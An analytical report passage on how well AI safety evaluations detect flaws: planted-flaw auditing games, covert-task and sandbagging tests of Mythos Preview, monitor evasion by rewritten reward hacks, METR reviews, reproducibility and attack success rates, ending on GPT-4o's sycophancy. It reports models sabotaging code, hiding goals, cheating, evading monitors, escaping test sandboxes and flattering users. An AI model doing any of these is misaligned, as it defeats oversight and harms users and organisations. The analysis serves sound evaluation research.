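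Added together, these make 15 detections out of 19, or 79%. With a 5% prior, a sensitivity of 79% would leave about a 1.1% chance of a flaw after a clean result. But the total mixes very different flaws, and several were fairly easy to find. Anthropic says that the Haiku model was the only one that it had extensively optimised to make the flaw hard to discover. It also chose the behaviour in the latest exercise because it would be hard to detect. The investigators found one of these two flaws, and one success in two attempts is compatible with almost any sensitivity. (The 95% interval runs from about 1% to 99%.)

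Planting known flaws and counting how many an evaluation finds gives only a rough estimate of its sensitivity unless many flaws are planted. An evaluation with a sensitivity of only 37% would still find three flaws out of three about 5% of the time. If an evaluation finds seven out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 35% to 93%. For a system with a 5% chance of having a flaw before testing, a clean result would then leave a chance of between about 0.4% and 3.3%. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 90%, investigators would have to find 29 planted flaws in a row.

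Anthropic writes that auditing detected the misaligned models in all the exercises before the latest one, but a footnote puts the detections at 7 out of 10. One of the three missed models deliberately did poor research in a way that could be mistaken for a lack of ability. This is one of the dangers the update is about, so missing it matters more than missing a harmless quirk.

The exercises also provide limited evidence about false alarms. In the Sonnet 4.5 exercise, the investigators correctly cleared two harmless models. In the Sonnet 4 exercise, the reviewers also found concerning behaviour, though less of it, in all four models meant to serve as sound comparisons. Anthropic attributes this to how it trained them.

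The latest audit missed a model that puts bugs into code, but only after someone has used it across several sessions with the same memory file. An audit that starts each conversation afresh would never trigger this behaviour. Anthropic had not trained the model to hide or deny the behaviour, so the model might have admitted to it if anyone had created the right circumstances.

Anthropic considers this consistent with its view that an audit may miss behaviour that rarely or never occurs in the situations it covers. It also says that a real model with this flaw would do no harm unless Anthropic's staff began using it in a way that triggered the flaw, and that its monitoring of models in use does detect the sabotage. Both points are fair, but they mean that safety from flaws like this one would depend on the monitoring and on staff not changing how they use the model. The clean audit would add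 almost no assurance.

### Could Mythos Preview have hidden its goals?

Anthropic bases its case for Mythos Preview on the argument that the flaw it fears most is also the one an audit is most likely to catch, rather than on detection rates. It distinguishes "coherent" misalignment, in which a model pursues bad goals in most of what it does, from "context-dependent" misalignment, in which only certain inputs bring out bad behaviour. A coherently misaligned model is more worrying because it would have more chances to do harm and could coordinate its actions over time. But it would also have to hide its goals in nearly every conversation, and one slip could expose it.

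The audit found no sign of such goals. Anthropic considers three explanations: the model has no unknown dangerous tendencies, it has some and hid them, or it has some that the assessment never brought out.

Anthropic cites tests of how well the model can keep a secret as evidence that it isn't hiding something. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a covert side task during ordinary work without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote out long reasoning, while earlier models almost never succeeded. In another test, Anthropic told models never to reveal a password, and no recent model reliably kept it from an automated investigator over long conversations.

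A model could also try to escape detection by misbehaving very rarely. Anthropic tested whether models could do this by asking them to perform a harmless action at a set low rate. Without an obvious source of randomness, the models tended never to perform it. This is evidence against a deliberate strategy of misbehaving once in 10,000 conversations, but not against a flaw that happens to be rare.

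These results make it less likely that the model hid its goals, but Anthropic accepts that it can't rule out sandbagging. It argues that scores on the covert tasks have risen plausibly from one generation of models to the next, and that a model would struggle to fake a score that fits the trend without visibly reasoning about it. This is reasonable, but it depends on the reasoning being visible, which the tests are partly meant to establish. Mythos Preview also did worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the password test and the rare-action test, which Anthropic calls surprising. In about 8% of episodes, a technical error exposed the model's private reasoning to the software that scores training runs, which may have taught the model to keep some things out of that reasoning.

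Other features of the tests could make the model look worse at hiding than it is. The secret was in the prompt, and a model may leak that more easily than a goal it acquired in training. Anthropic also did not fine-tune the model for these tasks, so a model trained to conceal secrets might do better.

To address the possibility that the assessment never brought out the behaviour, Anthropic relies mainly on records of its own staff using the model. Real work avoids the problem of a model recognising a staged scenario as a test, and it includes many of the situations in which sabotage would matter. But it is less varied and less hostile than a deliberate search for failures. Anthropic also notes that earlier Claude models showed no such goals after release, though it gives this less weight than before because Mythos Preview is a bigger step up in capability than previous models were.

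It concludes with "moderate confidence" that the model has no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk, and rates the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models. It doesn't give a figure for the audit's sensitivity. Omitting one seems right, since its exercises couldn't support a figure, but without it readers can't work out how much the clean result should lower their estimate of the risk.

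### One monitor, many detection rates

Anthropic has better measurements for its monitors, the AI systems that read transcripts and flag suspicious ones. In one test, the monitor it uses during training reliably detected about 90% of a set of known reward hacks, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly. Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite the transcripts of the reliably detected hacks. With one attempt, it could not get the monitor to rate any of them below the level that counts as a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and a view of the monitor's reasoning, it succeeded with about 40%.

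Results for the monitors of internal use vary even more. One flagged all three Sonnet 4.5 saboteurs but only 72% of a set of invented malicious reasoning passages. Another caught 87% of the attacks in a difficult public benchmark, but only 32% when Anthropic placed the attacks between long stretches of harmless text. In practice, the monitor checks a long transcript many times, so it should do better. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past the monitoring, and their best strategy worked almost every time.

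A monitor's sensitivity differs for each way of misbehaving, so any average depends on which ways the testers included. This also makes repeated chances to catch a model less reassuring. If a monitor catches 30% of attempts and each attempt is independent, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts. But if the model has found a strategy that the monitor almost always misses, ten attempts are only slightly more likely to get it caught than one. Anthropic thinks that Mythos Preview is unlikely to find such a strategy without inside knowledge or feedback from the monitor.

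### METR's reviews

METR has done outside reviews of several of these arguments. It first reviewed a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and endorsed Anthropic's estimate of the risk but questioned some of the evidence (METR, 2025). In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was about whether the alignment assessment would have caught a problem.

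METR gave two reasons why the assessment of Opus 4.6 might have missed problems. The model might have recognised the artificial scenarios as tests, which would make them less likely to reveal misbehaviour. The assessment had also missed some real misbehaviour of low severity, so there might be more that nobody had found. METR's own list of misbehaviour includes cheating. It found 19 runs with cheating by Opus 4.6 in its time-horizon tests, compared with five by Opus 4.5, though it hadn't checked the two models in the same way.

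Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was "very unlikely" to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the assessment. METR was "uncertain" about that claim. It could still accept the overall conclusion because a model with hidden goals would also need the skill to act on them and get past other safeguards. METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Developers don't have that evidence when they decide whether to release a model.

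METR applied the same reasoning to capabilities. Anthropic had relied on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five had at first given answers that pointed the other way, and changed them after Anthropic followed up. METR thought a survey like this would not reliably catch a worrying new capability. It recommended tests that the model could fail in a clear way, and a set of alignment checks that Anthropic would never use to improve its models. In the Mythos Preview update, Anthropic says it keeps its audits and monitors separate from training in roughly this way, though it does act on what they find.

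Anthropic revised its Opus 4.6 report in response, and METR withdrew two of its significant objections and six minor ones, but not those about the assessment's sensitivity. In May, METR reviewed a different argument, that Opus 4.6 and weaker models pose very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) was harsher. It found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion and that a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the risk.

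By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's verdict in the autumn followed the earlier pattern. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi says METR questioned the method of a risk report but affirmed that the risk is low.

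In these reviews, METR mostly checked whether Anthropic's reasoning held up. It didn't plant flaws to see whether Anthropic's audit would find them, so the reviews are not a positive control. METR also had to take many of Anthropic's statements on trust. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the Opus 4.6 review, though METR says the only change was to the wording of one minor point. In November, METR published a report on how fast Anthropic is developing AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the company's heavy redactions made that work harder for others to check.

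METR has also directly examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without humans knowing.

### Are planted flaws a fair test?

The main objection to auditing games is that a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident, in which case the detection rate is weak evidence about real models.

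Planted flaws are probably easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant them by briefly training a model on one behaviour, which may leave clearer traces than something the model picked up gradually over months of mixed training. The investigators also know that they are in an exercise, so they may keep looking when staff checking an ordinary release would have stopped. Most of the models in Anthropic's exercises were older and are probably worse at hiding flaws than the models the company now wants to clear for release.

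But a planted flaw can also be harder to find than an accidental one, because its designer can make it exploit a gap in the audit, as Anthropic did with the memory file. By contrast, the known misbehaviour of Mythos Preview was usually quite open. The model ignored instructions in order to get round technical obstacles, and only very rarely tried to cover this up.

*AuditBench* provides some evidence that detection rates depend heavily on how researchers plant the flaw. Its investigators had more success with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it than with models that had learned it from demonstrations, and thorough training against confessing made detection even harder. Anthropic's Sonnet 4 exercise probably comes closest to testing for a natural flaw, because the misalignment came from realistic versions of the company's own training. Its four detections are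 a small sample, but they are stronger evidence than four detections of an instruction to behave oddly would be.

I find the objection convincing against quoting a single figure, but not against running the exercises.

 

If an audit misses a planted flaw, however artificial, evaluators know that it can overlook behaviour of that kind. Anthropic learned of a specific gap from the memory-file exercise, and could close it by testing models over several linked sessions. Evaluators can conclude less from a detection, which shows only that the audit would probably find similar flaws planted in similar ways.

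Even an imprecise control narrows the range of reasonable risk estimates. Suppose an audit finds 80% of planted flaws, and evaluators think its sensitivity to natural ones could be as low as 30%. If the risk of a flaw was 5% before the audit, a clean result leaves a risk of between 1.0% and 3.6%. Without a control, the sensitivity could be close to zero, so the risk could still be almost 5%. Evaluators lose this benefit if they forget the range. If they assumed a sensitivity of 80% when the truth was 30%, they would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of more than three.

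Evaluators can also use a model's natural flaws as controls after someone finds them by other means. They would list the problems that users, monitors or outside researchers found, then count how many the audit had caught. Anthropic reports that the most concerning behaviour in early versions of Mythos Preview emerged when staff used the model for complex work, not in its evaluations. This count avoids the artificiality of planted flaws, but it includes only flaws that somebody noticed, so it would probably overstate how well an audit detects flaws that a model hides well.

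## Can the same evaluation be run twice?

Evaluators can measure an audit's sensitivity by testing it on planted flaws, but the figure applies to a new model only if they run the audit the same way again. Repetition also settles disputes, because testers must reproduce a failure before it refutes the claim that a model never behaves that way. Repeating a test of a large language model is hard because the model answers partly at random, its developer can change or withdraw it, and the result depends heavily on the software around it.

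### Three kinds of repetition

Testers can repeat an evaluation in three ways:

- The same team runs it again straight away and changes nothing. Any difference between the results is then random variation.
- The team reruns it months later. A difference may now also come from a change in the model or in the service that runs it.
- Outsiders build their own version, with their own harness. If they reach the same conclusion, it probably did not depend on choices peculiar to the first team.

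The Association for Computing Machinery calls a result reproducible if an independent group can get it with the original team's materials, and replicable if the group can get it with its own. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* that repeat tests of commercial models often fit neither definition, because the model may have changed and the materials may be incomplete.

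Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 papers from two software engineering conferences in 2024, 69 of which used OpenAI's models. Eighteen of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, but the materials ran for only five. The researchers partly reproduced two of those five studies and fully reproduced none. In the worst case, a paper had reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs correctly into other languages, but the model never got above 56% in 15 new runs. The paper had not stated which version of GPT-4 it used, so nobody can tell whether the model, the set-up or a mistake in one of the studies caused the gap.

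These papers were not safety evaluations, but a safety evaluation depends on the same conditions.

| What has to stay the same | How it can change |
|---|---|
| Weights | The developer updates the model, or tested an earlier checkpoint |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | The developer rewrites it, or testers leave it out |
| Filters | The developer switches them off for a test or adds one later |
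| Sampling settings | Testers allow more or less randomness |
| Hardware and rounding | The service moves to other chips or groups requests differently |
| Tools and memory | The harness lets the model keep more or less of its earlier work |
| Computing budget | A cap on tokens or time cuts answers short |
| Test items | Testers add, drop or reword tasks |
| Grader | A new rule or judge scores the same answer differently |

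Outsiders who access a model over the internet control the last four of these and partly control the sampling settings. For the rest, they depend on what the developer does and discloses.

### Different answers to the same prompt

Many models have a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly they choose their words. Even at a temperature of zero, when a model should always pick the most likely next token, it may give different answers to the same prompt, because computers round the result of each addition and the order of the additions can change the last digit. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. The order may change when a server groups requests differently. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards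 may differ.

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent each prompt in a set to two small models 20 or 30 times at a temperature of zero. For every 30 runs, GPT-4o mini, hosted by OpenAI, gave about seven different answers on average, and a Llama model on a local machine gave about three. Swapping in synonyms or rephrasing the prompt between runs more than doubled these numbers. The figures are rough, since Nicholson counted any change of wording as a different answer. Nicholson also dates the Llama model's release about a year too late, so the paper's other details should be treated with some caution.

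Testers of the newest models may not be able to choose a temperature. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do not accept the setting.

A change of wording doesn't matter if the score stays the same, but sometimes the score changes too. Angermeir and colleagues had GPT-3.5 look for security flaws in computer code and ran the same test 30 times. Its accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that were right, stayed between 50% and 54%, but its precision, the share of its alarms that were right, ranged from 50% to 82%. A team that ran the test once could have published a precision of 50% or 82% in good faith. Variation between runs therefore depends on the measure as well as the model, so testers have to check it for each measure they report.

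Randomness also complicates the rule that a failure has to be reproduced. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to some request one time in 100, and a tester sees it. A colleague who sends the same request ten more times has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer again. If the tester saved the original answer and can show that the harness worked, the failure happened, even if it doesn't recur in ten tries. Repeating the request measures how often the failure occurs.

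### Is a four-point drop a real change?

Suppose a model refuses 180 of 200 harmful requests (90%) in March and 172 of 200 (86%) in September. A reader might conclude that the model has become less safe.

The standard error measures how much a percentage would typically vary by chance. For a share p of n items, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which gives 2.1 percentage points for the first result and 2.5 for the second. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 3.2 points. The drop of four points is about 1.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 22% of the time, so the two results don't show that the model changed.

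They don't show that it stayed the same either, since the 95% interval for the change runs from a drop of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 2. Testers would need about 1,030 requests on each occasion to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 90% to 86%.

This calculation treats the two sets of requests as separate samples. If the testers used the same 200 requests both times and saved the individual results, a better method is to count the requests whose result changed. If eight refusals turned into harmful answers and no harmful answers turned into refusals, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the drop in refusals is probably real. If 20 results changed for the worse and 12 for the better, refusals also fall by eight, but the split could easily be chance. The published percentages would be the same in both cases, so readers need the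 individual results to distinguish them.

Even those results can mislead when the testers ran each item only once. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of small open-weight models in which single runs missed 42% of the items whose pass rate had changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those whose pass rate had not. Xu and Wu therefore put 900 questions to each of three OpenAI models 50 times, or 135,000 queries in all. They counted an item as changed only if its pass rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. To check the method, they shuffled the labels showing which model gave each answer. In at least 95% of the shuffles, the method found no changed items.

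From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on a set of hard mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points. The newer model did reliably better on 17% of the problems and reliably worse on 6%. Every comparison in the study had changes in both directions. Likewise, a new version of a model could begin to help with a few requests that the previous version had refused, even if the average refusal rate held steady or improved. A developer that reruns its safety tests after an update and compares only the averages would not notice these changes.

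### One name, several models

Developers often change a model without changing its name. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) gave OpenAI's models the same test, with the same prompts, at intervals over 18 months. The models had to predict an electrical property of a material from its chemical formula. The size of GPT-4's typical error differed from its average across the tests by up to 9%, GPT-3.5's by up to 19% and GPT-4o's by up to 43%. Venugopal and colleagues trace the largest shift to a change OpenAI made to the GPT-4o service on 20 November 2024. The smaller shifts could come from updates, hardware changes or leftover randomness, and a user cannot tell which.

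Changes to a model can make an evaluation hard to repeat even when the developer announces them. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several checkpoints of the model, some without safety training. Some were better at biology and chemistry tasks, others at hacking or working autonomously. Many of the dangerous-capability results come from whichever checkpoint scored highest. This is a cautious way to assess risk, but the results do not all describe a single model, and outsiders can't repeat them on the released version.

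Developers also withdraw models altogether. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, went back over an earlier set of measurements from the same project. Eight open-weight models, all hosted by one company, had each received up to 22 prompts and had to list the rules and conditions in them. Most of the rules carried explicit labels, which the models only had to copy, and each model repeated the task two to five times per prompt. Yet only 28% of the combinations of model and prompt gave the same list of items every time. Sarkar had ranked the models by how consistent they were, and then checked seven claims or assumptions behind the ranking:

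| Claim or assumption | What the audit found |
|---|---|
| One model is the least consistent | Held in 99% of random resamplings of the prompts |
| Another is the most consistent | Held in only 68% |
| The ranking does not depend on how the analyst merges repeated measurements | A second reasonable rule changed four of the eight rows |
| Results settle down after a certain number of runs | Depended on how one reads an ambiguous setting in the analysis |
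| Models from two developers cannot do the task | Withdrawn, because a time limit in the test software may have caused the failures |
| A consistent answer is a correct one | Not supported, since the most consistent models were not always the most accurate |
| Others can rerun the study | False, because the host had retired four of the eight models within ten weeks |

Only the first remained strongly supported. The host had also retired ten of the 15 models that Sarkar names anywhere in the study. The study was small and the task unusual, so the one-in-seven figure is weak evidence of how often other evaluations would fail such an audit. But the retirements did not depend on the task, and they would have stopped anyone from rerunning a safety test on the same models.

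The withdrawn claim may have resulted from too small a computing budget. Sarkar's software gave up on any answer that took more than 60 seconds and recorded a connection failure. Models that reason at length before answering could easily exceed that limit. Sarkar could not confirm that this had happened, because the host had since retired the models. In a separate check on 11 models that were still available, eight failed when limited to 1,500 tokens and succeeded with 8,000.

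### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. On the same day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two scores came from different harnesses. The Standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's models, lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

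The two headline scores also came from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The full results separate the two effects:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
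| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, changing the harness added 36 points to the score. On the Standard harness, the score varied by 45 points depending on the effort setting, but on the Provider Adapter harness it hardly changed. A tester who used only the Provider Adapter harness would have concluded that effort makes almost no difference to this model.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect with the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which did far better once the harness kept its reasoning and condensed its conversations. News coverage then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the outlet's own launch story made this comparison, but that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the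 gain was about 55 points rather than 92.

ARC Prize now publishes and labels both kinds of score because the Standard harness is better for comparing developers, while the Provider Adapter harness shows more of what a model can do with its maker's own tools. The latter is closer to what a safety tester wants to know about a dangerous capability. If a harness can change a puzzle score this much, outsiders can check little about a low score on a hacking test when the system card doesn't describe the harness.

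### When can attack success rates be compared?

Red teamers often report an attack success rate, usually the share of harmful requests that an attack gets the model to comply with. Developers and researchers compare these rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that a fix has worked. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these comparisons are invalid because the rates measure different things or measure the same thing badly.

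In a published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model, the new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and the older one on 31%. For the new attack, the researchers generated 392 answers to each request and let a scoring program pick the most promising, but for the older attack they generated only one. If each answer to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 answers will be harmful. The same attack on the same model could therefore have a success rate of 1% or 98%, depending on how many tries count as one attack.

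Chouldechova and colleagues then attacked another Llama 2 model simply by sending each plain request 50 times at a high temperature. They got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The best of 17 more elaborate attacks in an earlier study had reached 88%, also with about 50 tries, but most of the 17 did worse than plain repetition. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable.

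The measured effect of temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, depends on the number of tries. Across most sampling settings, about 20% of single answers were harmful, but the chance of at least one harmful answer in 49 tries rose with temperature. More randomness made harmful answers less likely for many requests and slightly more likely for others where the chance had been practically zero. The average stayed the same, but over 49 tries even a small chance often produces a harmful answer. Two teams that report the temperature but not the number of tries, or the reverse, could reach opposite conclusions about whether temperature affects safety.

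Even with the same requests and the same number of tries, the judge can create a difference that doesn't exist. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − α).

Suppose two models both comply with half of all harmful requests. For the first model, the judge correctly flags 90% of the answers that comply and wrongly flags 30% of those that don't. For the second model, the rates are 76% and 16%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, yet the first appears to comply 60% of the time and the second 46%. A judge's error rates can differ between models in practice too. Chouldechova and colleagues cite another team's finding that two judges often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models.

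The requests may not be harmful. One well-known set classifies "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" as a violation of developers' rules. Answering it raises a model's measured attack success rate, even though there is nothing wrong with answering.

Attack success rates are comparable only if the testers gave the attacker the same number of tries, drew the requests from the same population, and checked the judge separately on each model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the rate ambiguously and that readers usually can't correct the problem unless the testers kept very detailed logs.

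### Old results can change too

Evaluators may revise a result without running the model again. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it calculates time horizons, and the correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

METR (2026) explains the calculation. For each model it fits a curve that gives the probability of success on a task that takes a skilled person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

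Here h is the time horizon, the task length at which p is 50%, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software had included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve flatter than the data warranted. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so its 50% point lies near the longest tasks in the data. A flatter curve through the same high success rates reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon is too long.

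Better results can also lower the fitted horizon. When METR took its results for Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, and without them it could drop more steeply.

The choice of tasks made an even larger difference. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left those out, the horizon for Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons moved by 5% to 10%. Four public tasks in AI research, on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor, accounted for almost all of the difference. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

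The original figure can still be honest and useful. METR found that most reasonable alternatives give results within its published confidence intervals, which often extend from half the estimate to double it. But a rule requiring extra safeguards above a ten-hour horizon would have applied to Opus 4.6 under one defensible choice of tasks and not under another.

METR has made these revisions easy to follow. When it enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times (METR, 2026). METR gave the new series its own version number, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps the two series separate. It also links to the analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can redo the calculation. The human completion times are harder to reproduce, because METR had timed people on only five of its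 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

Graders change as well. After releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic improved its method for detecting cheating and applied it to the model's answers on a web-search test. In the version of the test that used several copies of the model together, the new method flagged 11 answers that the old one had passed. Anthropic blocked the leaked solutions and reran those problems, and the model solved eight of them without cheating. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic could make this correction only because it had kept the transcripts.

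A stricter or looser scoring rule can also change a conclusion. In Xu and Wu's comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 at following detailed instructions. When they scored the same answers with a rule that ignored small formatting differences, the drop was 0.04 points. Whether Sol is worse for a user therefore depends on whether their software can handle a stray heading or line break.

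### When the record of the conditions is wrong

All these comparisons assume that testers know the conditions they tested under. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cybersecurity tests in which models had reached real organisations' systems. In some cases the testers had misconfigured the test, and in others the models had escaped an environment meant to contain them.

Besides harming the organisations, such a test leaves a false record, because the written description says the network was isolated when the model had access to the internet. Another team that followed the description exactly would run a different test. The score may also be wrong, since a model that reaches the internet may find answers there or spend its effort on targets that nobody is scoring. Repeating the run would not reveal the mistake if the same misconfiguration were still in place.

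Testers can reduce this risk by checking conditions directly instead of copying them from a configuration file. For example, they can try to reach an outside website from inside the test before the model starts, and log all network traffic while the model runs. Careful teams make such errors too. AISI's testers found a misconfigured router in their simulated network.

Filters and other safeguards also belong in the record. Agents from one of OpenAI's tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI then built an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI specifies that Sol ran without the safeguards used in its public version. The 48% therefore doesn't measure how often the public version would do this, and the comparison with Astra is fair only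 if Astra ran under the same conditions.

### What can testers restore?

The simplest remedy is to run the evaluation several times, which shows how much a result varies by chance. Reporting the spread stops readers from treating noise as a change. Repeated runs don't fix an error that recurs every time, such as a broken tool or a biased judge, and they don't make up for a small set of test items. Running 200 requests 50 times each gives precise pass rates for those 200 requests, but the testers still have only 200 examples of what people might ask.

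Developers can also offer pinned versions, which users request by a dated name instead of a general one such as "GPT-4o". OpenAI promises not to make changes to a pinned model that affect its outputs. That should prevent the sudden shifts that Venugopal and colleagues saw, and testers have little reason not to use a pinned version. Yet of the 18 studies that Angermeir and colleagues tried to run, ten had not specified an exact version in their code. Outsiders also can't verify the promise. Sarkar notes that a user who requests a model by name cannot prove which weights produced the answer, and that an unannounced change would look just like random variation. A pinned version also becomes unavailable when the developer retires it.

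Archived weights solve that problem, because anyone who holds them can run the same model years later. Venugopal and colleagues suggest using open-weight models with frozen checkpoints for work that needs long-term stability. For a closed model, the developer could keep the tested checkpoint and let an auditor run it on request, without making the weights available to attackers. The archive would also need the system prompt, the filters and the harness, since the weights alone don't determine how the product behaves. Some conditions can't be archived. For example, a model that searches the web will find different pages next year, some of which may discuss the test.

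Keeping complete logs of what the model received and produced probably brings the most benefit for the effort. Sarkar could reanalyse the study after half the models had become unavailable only because 293 raw outputs had survived. Xu and Wu published every response so that others can apply their own scoring rules without querying the models again. With logs, a third party can correct grading errors, recount the tries in an attack or compare results item by item. Logs can't show how the model would have answered other questions, and they omit any conditions that went unrecorded. Developers have good reason not to publish transcripts that contain instructions for making a weapon, though they could show them to an auditor.

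Guidance on reporting can make the other remedies more common. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models, covering how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. If developers followed such guidance, outsiders would at least know what they were trying to repeat. But the guidance is voluntary, and even a well-documented test can't be rerun on a retired model. Badges for good documentation are also not a reliable substitute for trying to rerun a test. Angermeir and colleagues found that half of the papers whose materials had earned a "reusable" badge from reviewers no longer met its requirements a year later.

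### Tests by other teams

None of these measures shows whether a conclusion depends on one team's methods. To find out, another team has to test the same model in its own way. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. The exchange was valuable because each company used tests that the other had not designed or trained its models against.

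It was not a strict replication. OpenAI said the companies were not aiming for exact like-for-like comparisons, since each knew its own models much better and had different access to them. The results also depended on what counted as good behaviour. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more and got more wrong. Anthropic's models therefore do better if the score penalises only false answers, but OpenAI's may do better if it rewards correct ones.

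In November 2024, government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, covering its general knowledge, tendency to make things up and command of several languages. One aim was to learn how to get reproducible results across countries. An open-weight model suits this aim because every institute can in principle run identical weights and attribute any disagreement to the prompts, the harness, the translation or the grader.

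Joint testing does not always involve repetition. The American and British institutes ran separate but complementary tests on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024. Dividing the work lets testers cover more risks in the few days they often get, but if one institute's test harness is broken, the other's results won't reveal it. To check each other's results, the institutes would have to spend some of that time on the same question.

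Agreement between two institutes is weaker evidence if they share materials. If they use the same test items and the same grader, they will repeat each other's mistakes. But if they build everything separately, they may disagree for reasons unrelated to the model. To find the cause of a disagreement, they can start with independent tests and then share one component at a time. If their results converge when both use the same grader, differences between their graders caused the disagreement. This method requires continued access to an unchanged model, which only the developer can provide if the model is closed.

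## How well have results before release predicted what happened after it?

Two teams can test the same model, agree on the result, and both be wrong about how it will behave once people use it. Checking whether the tests predicted its behavior requires comparing what the developer concluded before release with what happened afterwards. Companies have described a few cases in detail, and OpenAI researchers have checked numerical forecasts against real conversations.

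### A flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

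Before the launch, OpenAI tested the update's mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Its safety tests mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and measured how they reacted. The results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

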